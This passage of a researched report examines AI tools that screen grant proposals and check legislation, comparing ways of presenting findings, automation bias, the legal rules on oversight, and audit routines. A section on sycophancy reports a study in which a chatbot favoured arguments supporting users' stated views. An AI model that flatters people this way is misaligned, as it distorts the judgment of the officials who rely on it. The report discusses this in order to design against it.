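In both Portuguese programmes, a reviewer still handles every application. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) examines a riskier use, in which software decides which proposals reach expert reviewers. It compares two automated methods with a screening committee's decisions on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. The committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected the other 636.

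One method searched each proposal's objectives for words on a hand-made list designed to favour policy research over technology research. The paper calls this method TF-IDF, after a standard formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. However, the keyword matches alone decided each case. The other method used a language model to check whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes.

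| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chose it, method kept it | 255 | 148 |
| Committee chose it, method excluded it | 68 | 175 |
| Committee rejected it, method kept it | 115 | 96 |
| Committee rejected it, method excluded it | 521 | 540 |
| Recall (share of the committee's choices kept) | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Precision (share of kept proposals that the committee chose) | 68.92% | 60.66% |

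The language model would have excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. Its accuracy of 71.7% is misleading, because a rule that rejected every proposal would have been 66.3% accurate.

Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that wrongly excluding a proposal has very different consequences from wrongly keeping one. Reviewers can still reject a proposal that was wrongly kept, though it takes up some of their time. They never see one that was wrongly excluded, so nobody is likely to discover the mistake, and the applicants receive no substantive assessment of their work.

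The language model wrongly kept 19 fewer proposals than the keyword method but wrongly excluded 107 more. It would be the better choice only if an unnecessary review were more than 5.6 times as bad as losing a proposal that the committee wanted (107/19 = 5.6), which few funders would accept.

The keyword method also looks doubtful as an automatic filter. Compared with sending all 959 proposals to peer review, it would have avoided 521 unnecessary reviews but lost 68 proposals that the committee wanted, or one for every 7.7 reviews avoided. A funder might reasonably prefer to pay for the reviews. The method could still help officials decide which proposals to read first.

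The study provides little evidence about language models in general, because Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model and added strict rules that excluded any proposal containing phrases outside the programme's scope. A proposal to study how a technology should be regulated might well contain such a phrase, so the rules, rather than the model, may have caused some of the 175 wrong exclusions. The paper does not separate the two. The researchers also do not report testing their keywords on proposals they had not seen when they wrote the list, so the recall they report for the keyword method may be too high.

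They argue that the comparison still shows a structural risk in conservative filters, and that officials can trace a keyword-based decision to a particular word. This traceability is an advantage regardless of which model they tested.

The language model might have been more useful as a second check on the keyword method. It kept 94 proposals that the keyword method excluded, so excluding only the proposals that both methods rejected would have kept 464 instead of 370. The paper does not report how many of the 94 the committee had chosen. If it was 40, the combined rule would have raised recall from 79% to 91% and added 54 unnecessary reviews.

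In the Portuguese home-energy programme, the most harmful error is to miss a real discrepancy and mark the field as needing no verification, because nobody is likely to look at it again. The programme may then pay an invalid claim, whereas a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes. Marques and colleagues nevertheless gave priority to reducing false alarms when they chose a model, because false alarms add to the manual work. They chose GPT-4o based on a blind comparison of ten business summaries, where it won 21 of 30 votes against Gemini 1.5 Pro. That test did not measure how often either model would miss a wrong invoice. An agency that uses such a system should keep checking a random sample of the fields the system passes.

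### Tools for bills and existing regulations

There is less evidence on tools that check legislation. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes SweetREX, a tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) presented to the US housing department in summer 2025. SweetREX recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each housing regulation. Lawyers then review the recommendations, and agency staff make the final decision.

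TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, reports that a DOGE tool at the department, probably the same one, covered 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One employee said it had made several errors. That account leaves out how many sections the employee had checked and how serious the errors were, so it doesn't give an error rate.

The instructions to staff would also have made agreement with the tool hard to interpret. Under them, the proposed deletions were "the default case", and anyone who disagreed was to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. A lawyer who agreed with a deletion and a lawyer who had not read the regulation would both have left the space empty. According to TechSpot, the wider plan was to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations, so the target was set before the analysis. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop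 that they do not show whether the department rescinded any rule on the tool's advice.

House Republicans have a tool, nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", for a narrower legal question. The US Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that are "extraneous" to the budget instructions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) explains. A Senate official, the parliamentarian, reviews the provisions, and her rulings removed several Republican policies from the 2025 tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that a group of conservative members developed the tool to write provisions that comply with the rule. According to Deseret News (2026), its developers trained it on thousands of documents about the rule, and members hope to find problems in their bill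 before the parliamentarian does.

Neither article gives test results, but past rulings would be a good way to test the tool. The developers could withhold every document about the 2025 bill from the tool, have it predict which provisions the parliamentarian would reject, and compare its predictions with her rulings.

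## How should findings be presented to the people who decide?

The deregulation tool at the US housing department gave staff a recommendation on each rule. It could instead have listed what each rule requires, which statute mandates it and who relies on it. For every finding, developers of an evaluator must choose whether to recommend an action or only provide information. Researchers have run experiments on this choice, mostly in medicine and law.

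### The argument against recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, yet most decision software works like Bluster.

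Miller argues that a recommendation takes control from the decision-maker because the software picks the option under discussion. The person must then judge both the case and the software's reliability. People often misjudge the software, so some ignore good advice and others follow bad advice. Developers have tried to fix this by adding explanations, but these give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so they don't help someone who wants to know the reasons for an alternative. Miller regards such explanations as persuasion, and he cites experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

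Miller proposes that software should give evidence for and against each option and let the person choose which options to examine. In his example of a skin lesion, the software narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor can open each one. The lesion's location, colour and scarring are evidence for one type of cancer, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness are evidence against it. Miller also draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

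Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI", meaning AI that helps a person evaluate options. A model that grades proposals, for example by giving a bill 58 out of 100, is not evaluative AI in this sense and does what Bluster does.

He acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and accepts that recommendations may work better at scale. His description fits a vote on a bill but not a check of 80,000 energy claims. None of the forms of support he compares, including his own, helps determine what the affected people value.

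### Testing evidence against advice

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house prices. The researchers asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A statistical model had also predicted the prices from six features, such as age and location, and the researchers chose houses so that it was wrong about half of them.

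The software expressed the evidence as weights. For a price class h and a feature x,

weight(h, x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the class and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced ones. An old house then has a weight of log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 for "low", −0.15 for "medium" and −1.50 for "high".

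One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence on that price. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The last group saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Chose the model's price when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
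| Chose another price when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Evidence on all three prices gave the best score, and the differences in time were small enough to be due to chance. Over-reliance fell partly because people cannot copy a prediction they cannot see. But hiding the prediction did not improve decisions on its own, so the evidence on the alternatives seems to have helped.

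Balanced evidence can also mislead. For one house, the evidence favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". According to Le and colleagues, every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from AI output that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between output formats, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before answering "yes".

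The researchers separated the two effects with signal detection theory. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F the share of false ones, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose one lawyer confirms 60% of an evaluator's real findings and 20% of its false ones, while another confirms 80% and 40%. If half the findings are real, both lawyers are right 70% of the time, and both have a sensitivity of 1.09. But the second lawyer has a lower threshold for confirming a finding (−0.29, compared with 0.29 for the first), and so confirms twice as many false findings. An office that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

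Compared with no help, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation caused no significant change, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. People who knew more about word puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no higher. The researchers conclude that expertise gives no protection, but knowledge of word puzzles is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

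### Results with doctors

Professionals sometimes did better with a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 trauma clinicians decide under time pressure whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than with no help, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no help, but it was not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation either, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference. Neither form of help changed how long decisions took.

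The summary condensed the patient's data but left out the case for and against each treatment, which Miller proposes including. Clinicians questioned the summary less than the recommendation, and one called it "pretty objective". People deciding on a bill may likewise question a summary of it less than a recommendation.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of output from GPT-4 by giving 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed that diagnosis in 63% to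 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

This suggests that giving people a list of options may not keep them open-minded. A ranked list still puts one option first, and the short justifications in this one argued for each diagnosis without setting out the evidence against it. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because that prompt also made GPT-4 more accurate. With it, 80% of GPT-4's diagnoses were correct, compared with 65% of the top diagnoses on the ranked lists. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning format had no significant advantage.

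### Automation bias and judging first

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an example of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, so the effect may be smaller with a tool whose mistakes people have already seen.

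Judges seem to react differently from radiologists. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and finds at most a modest effect on judges and no clear sign that they rely on it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A legislature therefore can't assume that its lawyers will react like either group.

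One remedy for over-reliance is to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's. Miller reports that such "cognitive forcing" slightly reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, but didn't significantly improve performance and was the format people liked least. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice even when it was more accurate than they were, so judging first protects people from bad advice partly by making them resist advice in general.

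A person's first judgment also still influences their final one after they see advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw advice and then revised the forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, the first forecast kept about a third of the weight in the final one. If an official expects 30,000 applications and both sources predict 60,000, the final forecast would be around 50,000. Whether this is more accurate than the first forecast depends on how close the official and the AI sources each were to the actual number.

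A chatbot can also favor arguments for a person's view once it learns what that view is. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people stated their leanings on various problems and then discussed the problems with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. An evaluator should therefore complete its checks before an official enters an opinion, and the software should keep that opinion out of the model's prompt.

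If readers had to judge every point of a long bill before seeing the evaluator's findings, they would repeat the work it is meant to save them. Judging first makes more sense for the few questions where a wrong finding would do serious harm and the reader can form a view quickly.

### Quoted evidence in a Los Angeles court

The experiment closest to an evaluator's work concerns default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases. Staff attorneys there have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

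The researchers' tool checks the requirements one at a time. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 extracts the quotations and tables that bear on it. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its finding only from the extracts that remain. In one example, the creditor must state the date of the last payment. The screen shows the recommendation "Satisfied", a one-sentence explanation, the quoted sentence with the date and a link to page 2 of the complaint. Below them, the reviewer enters a decision.

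In a randomised test, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, and half the students used the tool. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the tool alone and 94% for students with the tool. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

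The tool helped most when the evidence was spread over many pages. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%. Quotations may help less when the fault is an omission, such as a missing document or the missing enforcement body in the insulation bill. Both groups caught only half of the defects in the debt's chain of ownership, although there were only six.

All students with the tool saw both recommendations and quotations, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives a clue. Among 206 law students who read legal complaints, AI highlighting of passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

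Peer reviewers of scientific papers do work similar to that of grant reviewers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers at a large machine-learning conference to a complete ban on language models, and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging. Scores and acceptance rates were almost the same under both policies. The comparison understates any effect of using a model, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using one. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported a use that it forbade. Telling reviewers to use a general chatbot only for comprehension is therefore weak protection. If a tool never output an overall judgment, reviewers in a hurry would at least have none to copy from it.

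At another conference, reviewers saw complete AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that most of them said the AI reviews did not change their evaluation. This is weak evidence that the AI reviews had no influence, because people may not notice a change in how much evidence they require.

Training also affects whether officials use a tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to a language-model assistant. Judges with access were more likely to adopt it if their training covered the tool itself.

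### Five ways to report on a bill

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an interface's design shapes how judges can and will use a model's output. The same should hold for legislators. Five common formats for presenting findings each leave out different things.

| Format | What the reader gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
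| One overall score | A grade or rank | Which faults exist, where they are and how serious they are |
| Radar chart | A score for each criterion | The text behind each score |
| Checklist | The result of every check, including those passed | The size of each fault and the evidence for it |
| Findings with quoted passages | Each fault, its place and its evidence | An overview, and any fault that the evaluator missed |
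| Two opposed cases | The main arguments on each side | How strong the two sides really are |

A single score is the easiest format to use and the hardest to dispute. A radar chart shows more, by drawing each criterion as a spoke and joining the scores into a polygon. Readers tend to notice the size of the polygon, which depends on the order of the spokes. With five scores r₁ to r₅, such as those for the five attributes of the Harvard instrument, the area is

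½ sin 72° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁).

If a radar chart shows two scores of 80 and three of 20, the polygon's area is 53% larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when a low one separates them. A bar chart avoids this problem.

A checklist shows the reader what the evaluator looked for, so omissions are visible. It may help even without AI. The unaided law students in the Los Angeles experiment, who had an explicit list of requirements and more time, rejected more defective cases than the court had. But a bare "no" beside "funding covers commitments" doesn't show whether the gap is €15 or €15 million.

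Quoted passages let the reader check a finding, and they work well for faults that appear in a specific passage. But they take up more room than a checklist, and twenty trivial findings can make a serious one easy to miss. A checklist with quotations under each failed item, sorted by how much harm the fault could do, would combine the strengths of both. Prose summaries are riskier as the main format because a reviewer can paste them into a decision without reading them, as the near-identical Portuguese summaries suggest.

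Two opposed cases suit questions of judgment, such as whether the insulation bill is fair to tenants. The debates that helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment used this format. For arithmetic, the format can create a dispute where none exists. A model told to defend the €45 million might argue that the money is enough because households will take up only three-quarters of the grants. That forecast is reasonable, but a hurried reader may mistake it for a rebuttal of the arithmetic.

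### The €15 million shortfall as a finding

A complete finding on the insulation bill's budget could look like this. The clause numbers and the test record are invented, like the bill.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Arithmetic: does the appropriation cover the grants? |
| Passages | Clause 4: "The scheme shall provide 40,000 grants." Clause 6: "Each grant shall be €1,500." Clause 31: "This Act appropriates €45 million for the grants." |
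| Source | The bill as introduced on 3 March, pages 5, 7 and 46 |
| Calculation | 40,000 × €1,500 = €60 million; €60 million − €45 million = €15 million |
| Status | Inconsistent: the appropriation is €15 million too small for the grants at the full rate |
| Confidence | Sum: exact, calculated by software. Reading that the three clauses concern the same grants: high; 47 of 50 such readings were correct in the office's last test |
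| Not checked | Money from other acts or next year's budget; administrative costs; how many households will apply; amendments after 3 March |
| Question for the committee | Should the bill provide more money, fewer grants or smaller grants, or name another source for the remaining €15 million? |

A clerk can confirm this in a couple of minutes by opening three pages and multiplying two numbers. The confidence field has two parts because the finding can be wrong in two ways, and a single figure such as "94% confident" would not show the clerk which one to check. Here the clerk can trust the multiplication but should check whether clause 31 covers only the first year of a longer scheme.

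The status is a claim about the text. It does not advise the committee to reject the bill or to choose a particular correction. If members want help with the choice, the evaluator can set out each option as Miller proposes:

- An appropriation of €60 million would pay for every grant in full, but the state would have to find another €15 million.
- Funding 30,000 grants would keep to the budget and the promised amount, but 10,000 fewer homes would receive one.
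- Grants of €1,125 would reach all 40,000 homes within the budget, but each household would get €375 less.

Smaller grants might also attract fewer applicants. That would be a forecast, so the evaluator should label it as one or leave it out.

A single score would hide nearly all of these findings. Suppose the evaluator runs 40 checks and the insulation bill fails four, because of the budget, the misquoted report, the circular definitions and the missing enforcement body. It would score 90%, and so would a bill with four misnumbered clauses. If the insulation bill's sponsors corrected only the quotation, its score would rise to 92.5%, but the €15 million would still be missing. Giving the budget check more weight would lower the score, but a member who saw only the score still wouldn't know that the bill was short of money, or by how much.

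### When advice is faster or more accurate

The main objection to withholding advice is that a person may use the evidence less well than the model does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was.

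One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

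Language models have produced similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part at all when the AI is more accurate and no legal or ethical reason requires it.

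The house-price experiment shows how much the answer depends on the model's accuracy. Its model was wrong half the time, which favours any format that makes people follow it less. Suppose people keep behaving as they did in that experiment, and every departure from a wrong prediction leads to the right answer. If p is the share of the model's predictions that are right, the share of correct decisions is

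0.822p + 0.261(1 − p) with the prediction, and 0.756p + 0.467(1 − p) with evidence on every price.

Showing the prediction and using the evidence format lead to the same share of correct decisions when the model is right about 76% of the time. When the model is right 90% of the time, showing the prediction gives 77% correct decisions and the evidence format gives 73%. The true break-even point would be lower, because people who reject a wrong price may choose another wrong one. People might also follow a better model more often once they had seen it succeed.

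The extra time needed without a recommendation depends on the number of decisions. Benk and Miller's participants took about 20 seconds longer on each one. At that rate, 30 findings on a bill would take ten more minutes, which a committee can spare. The 80,000 Portuguese energy claims, with about 35 fields each, would take roughly 15,000 more hours. There was no such delay in the house-price experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide to the scale.

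There is little reason to withhold the evaluator's conclusion about a verifiable property. The status field should show that the money is €15 million short, with the evidence beside it. The Los Angeles results suggest that people can work faster and more accurately when they have both. Making readers infer the shortfall from three quoted clauses would waste their time. The case for withholding advice is stronger for the decision on the bill itself. Members disagree about who should receive the money, so they have no agreed standard for what makes a decision "more accurate".

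Offices can also help staff learn when to trust the tool. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Explanations were associated with better joint human–AI results when people learned how their decisions turned out, and with worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation. An office could still tell its lawyers each month which findings had proved wrong, with little effort.

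To choose between formats, a legislature should measure how each one affects a specific decision. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, by Jessica Hullman, recommends this for explanations in general, after first calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain. For bills, the decision might be whether to return a draft for correction. The office could plant funding errors in old drafts, give different lawyers the same findings in different formats, and count how many errors they catch and how many sound drafts they send back. If lawyers already catch 98 of 100 planted errors unaided, no format can help them catch more than two more, so the office should test a fault that is harder to spot, such as a misquoted source.

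## Which rules and routines keep the decision with people?

An official may sign a rejection letter after reading only the word "inconsistent" in an evaluator's report. The official has formal control, meaning the legal power to accept or reject the report. Actual control also requires that the official would notice if the report were wrong and decide differently.

How often people overrule a system is a poor measure of their control over it. Suppose an evaluator reports 1,000 findings, of which 50 are wrong, and two lawyers each review all of them and reject 40. The first lawyer rejects findings at random and catches about two of the wrong ones. The second rejects 36 wrong findings and four correct ones. Both have an override rate of 4%, but the first lets 96% of the errors through and the second 28%. An office can tell the two apart only if it knows which findings are wrong, for example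 because it planted some errors itself.

### When a score counts as a decision

Courts have had to decide who is in control when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the result to lenders. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for the article to apply: someone takes a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was about the first condition, because the lender, not SCHUFA, grants or refuses the loan.

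The Court read "decision" broadly. PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. It also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender took a decision. The applicant could then ask the lender how the score came about, but the lender would not know, and SCHUFA would not have to explain. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. The GDPR allows exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

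The judgment matters for evaluators that score people's applications. If a vendor scored households' requests for insulation grants, and a ministry refused nearly everyone who scored below 50, the vendor could be making automated decisions even though an official signed every letter. The Court did not say how often a ministry must follow the scores for its reliance to count as strong, so a ministry could not protect itself by having staff overrule one score in 20. The judgment does not cover evaluators that score bills or companies' applications for export grants, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

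SB 947, a new California employment law, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person "corroborate" the output, notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used. The governor has since signed the bill (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). The law does not cover grants or bills, but a funding office could require corroboration too, provided that staff check the source and don't merely record that they agree.

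### Does Article 14 cover policy evaluators?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

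These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Annex III does not list the checking of bills. It covers tools that help judges interpret the law and tools meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but a legislative drafting office is not a court, and a vote in parliament is neither an election nor a referendum. So a system that only checks the insulation bill for contradictions and funding gaps is very probably outside Article 14.

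The annex may cover some checks on funding applications. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether individuals qualify for essential public assistance. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance, so a system that evaluates poor households' applications for insulation grants might count. A system that checks companies' applications for export funding would not. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, unless they profile individuals. A system that only compares the price on an invoice with the price on a form may be exempt, but one that ranks households by need probably would not be.

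A legislature can still adopt Article 14's list voluntarily. It would need to add a test of whether its staff can do what the list requires, because the article mainly covers what the system must make possible.

### The California proposal on AI and lawmaking

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, announced a proposed amendment on AI in lawmaking to Article IV of the state constitution, which governs the legislature. Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment* (2026) reports that a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Krell did not specify who would determine whether that had happened, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded that such a rule needs to be precise about what people may not use and who may not use it. The legislature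 and then the voters would have to approve the amendment, according to *California Lawmaker Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Drafting Legislation* (2026), also from Focal News.

The two articles describe different rules. The second describes a ban on drafting with AI, as does a photo caption in the NPR story that the radio station WCBE republished. A drafting ban would allow evaluators unless they proposed new wording, but it would prohibit a member from using a chatbot to polish a sentence, even if the member then reviewed every word. A ban on replacing human decisions would permit this. However, a committee that drafted its bill without AI might break that ban if it cut every flagged clause without reading the evaluator's findings.

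Invalidity is also a severe penalty for something that is hard to prove. A company that wanted to escape a law could search the legislature's records for signs that members had followed a model too closely. Keeping detailed logs would then make a law easier to challenge than keeping none. An amendment could avoid this by requiring a record of AI use and treating a complete record as evidence in the law's favour.

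### Green's criticism of human oversight

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He identified two flaws. First, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, because the policies therefore don't work, they give agencies false confidence in doubtful systems and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the human overseers.

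Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. Green did not recommend letting algorithms decide alone.

Later work has mostly supported Green's claim about the first flaw. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had practised for several rounds. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), describes a problem close to the second flaw. It warns that human oversight can lead both the organisation and the people affected to assume wrongly that a system will always perform reliably.

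Walter's conclusion is narrower than Green's. He would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case, and the article in The Parliament Magazine recommends that the AI Act require tests of oversight. Walter also complained that the Act, then still a draft, did not consider human error in supervision. That is an overstatement, since Article 14 mentions automation bias, but telling people about a bias does little to reduce it.

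The results with evaluators are less discouraging when people can check the evidence. In the Los Angeles court experiment, law students who saw quoted passages caught most of the tool's mistakes. In the house-price experiment, where participants could not look up the right answer, people who saw a wrong prediction usually followed it. The experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the difference in results, but they suggest that Green's criticism applies more strongly to forecasts than to findings with a page reference. Even in Los Angeles, the students with the tool were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone.

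Even if Green is right about accuracy, there are other reasons to leave the vote to people. Legislators decide on bills because voters can remove them, and because someone has to choose between the interests of landlords and tenants. These reasons would hold even if legislators never caught an error. But they do not show that people will catch the evaluator's mistakes, so an office needs other ways to find them.

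### Random reviews, reasons and replies

Rules that send certain cases to a person, like the triggers in a policy skill, cover only the problems their designers foresaw. Lawyers can look for other mistakes by fully reviewing a random sample of the items the evaluator marked clear.

The sample also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose an evaluator clears 2,000 clauses in a year and correctly reports 60 faults elsewhere. Lawyers review 150 of the cleared clauses and find three faults. At that 2% rate, the evaluator probably missed about 40 faults in all, so its recall is about 60/(60 + 40) = 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 8 to 115, which puts recall between 34% and 88%. Even if the lawyers found no faults in the sample, up to 2% of the cleared clauses could still be faulty. The office should mix in some clauses that the evaluator flagged, so that the lawyers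 don't know which ones it cleared.

Offices also need to record why people overrule a finding. The log should hold the finding, the person's decision, the reason and the passage that supports it. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing becomes the easier choice, as it was for the housing department staff who reviewed the deregulation tool's proposals. An office could correct this by asking for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances too. Offices can also use the reasons to find sources the evaluator lacks. If lawyers reject the same type of finding 20 times because an older act already covers the point, the office should add that act to the evaluator's sources.

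A proposal's sponsors often know something that its text leaves out. The sponsors of the insulation bill might answer the €15 million finding by pointing to money already promised in next year's budget. The office should send them the finding and its evidence before the committee sees it, set a deadline for their reply, and attach the reply to the report. Someone who did not confirm the original finding should judge whether the reply settles it. The GDPR already gives individuals similar rights for some permitted automated decisions. They can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

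Replies and appeals reveal only the errors that hurt applicants. Applicants will complain if they lose a grant because of a misread invoice, but not if they receive one because the system missed a false invoice. An agency with few successful appeals may still be paying many invalid claims, and only the random reviews would show it.

### Retesting and separate models

An office should keep a fixed set of test clauses with known answers and run it after every change to the model, the prompt or the rubric. It should also run the set at regular intervals, in case the vendor has updated the model without notice.

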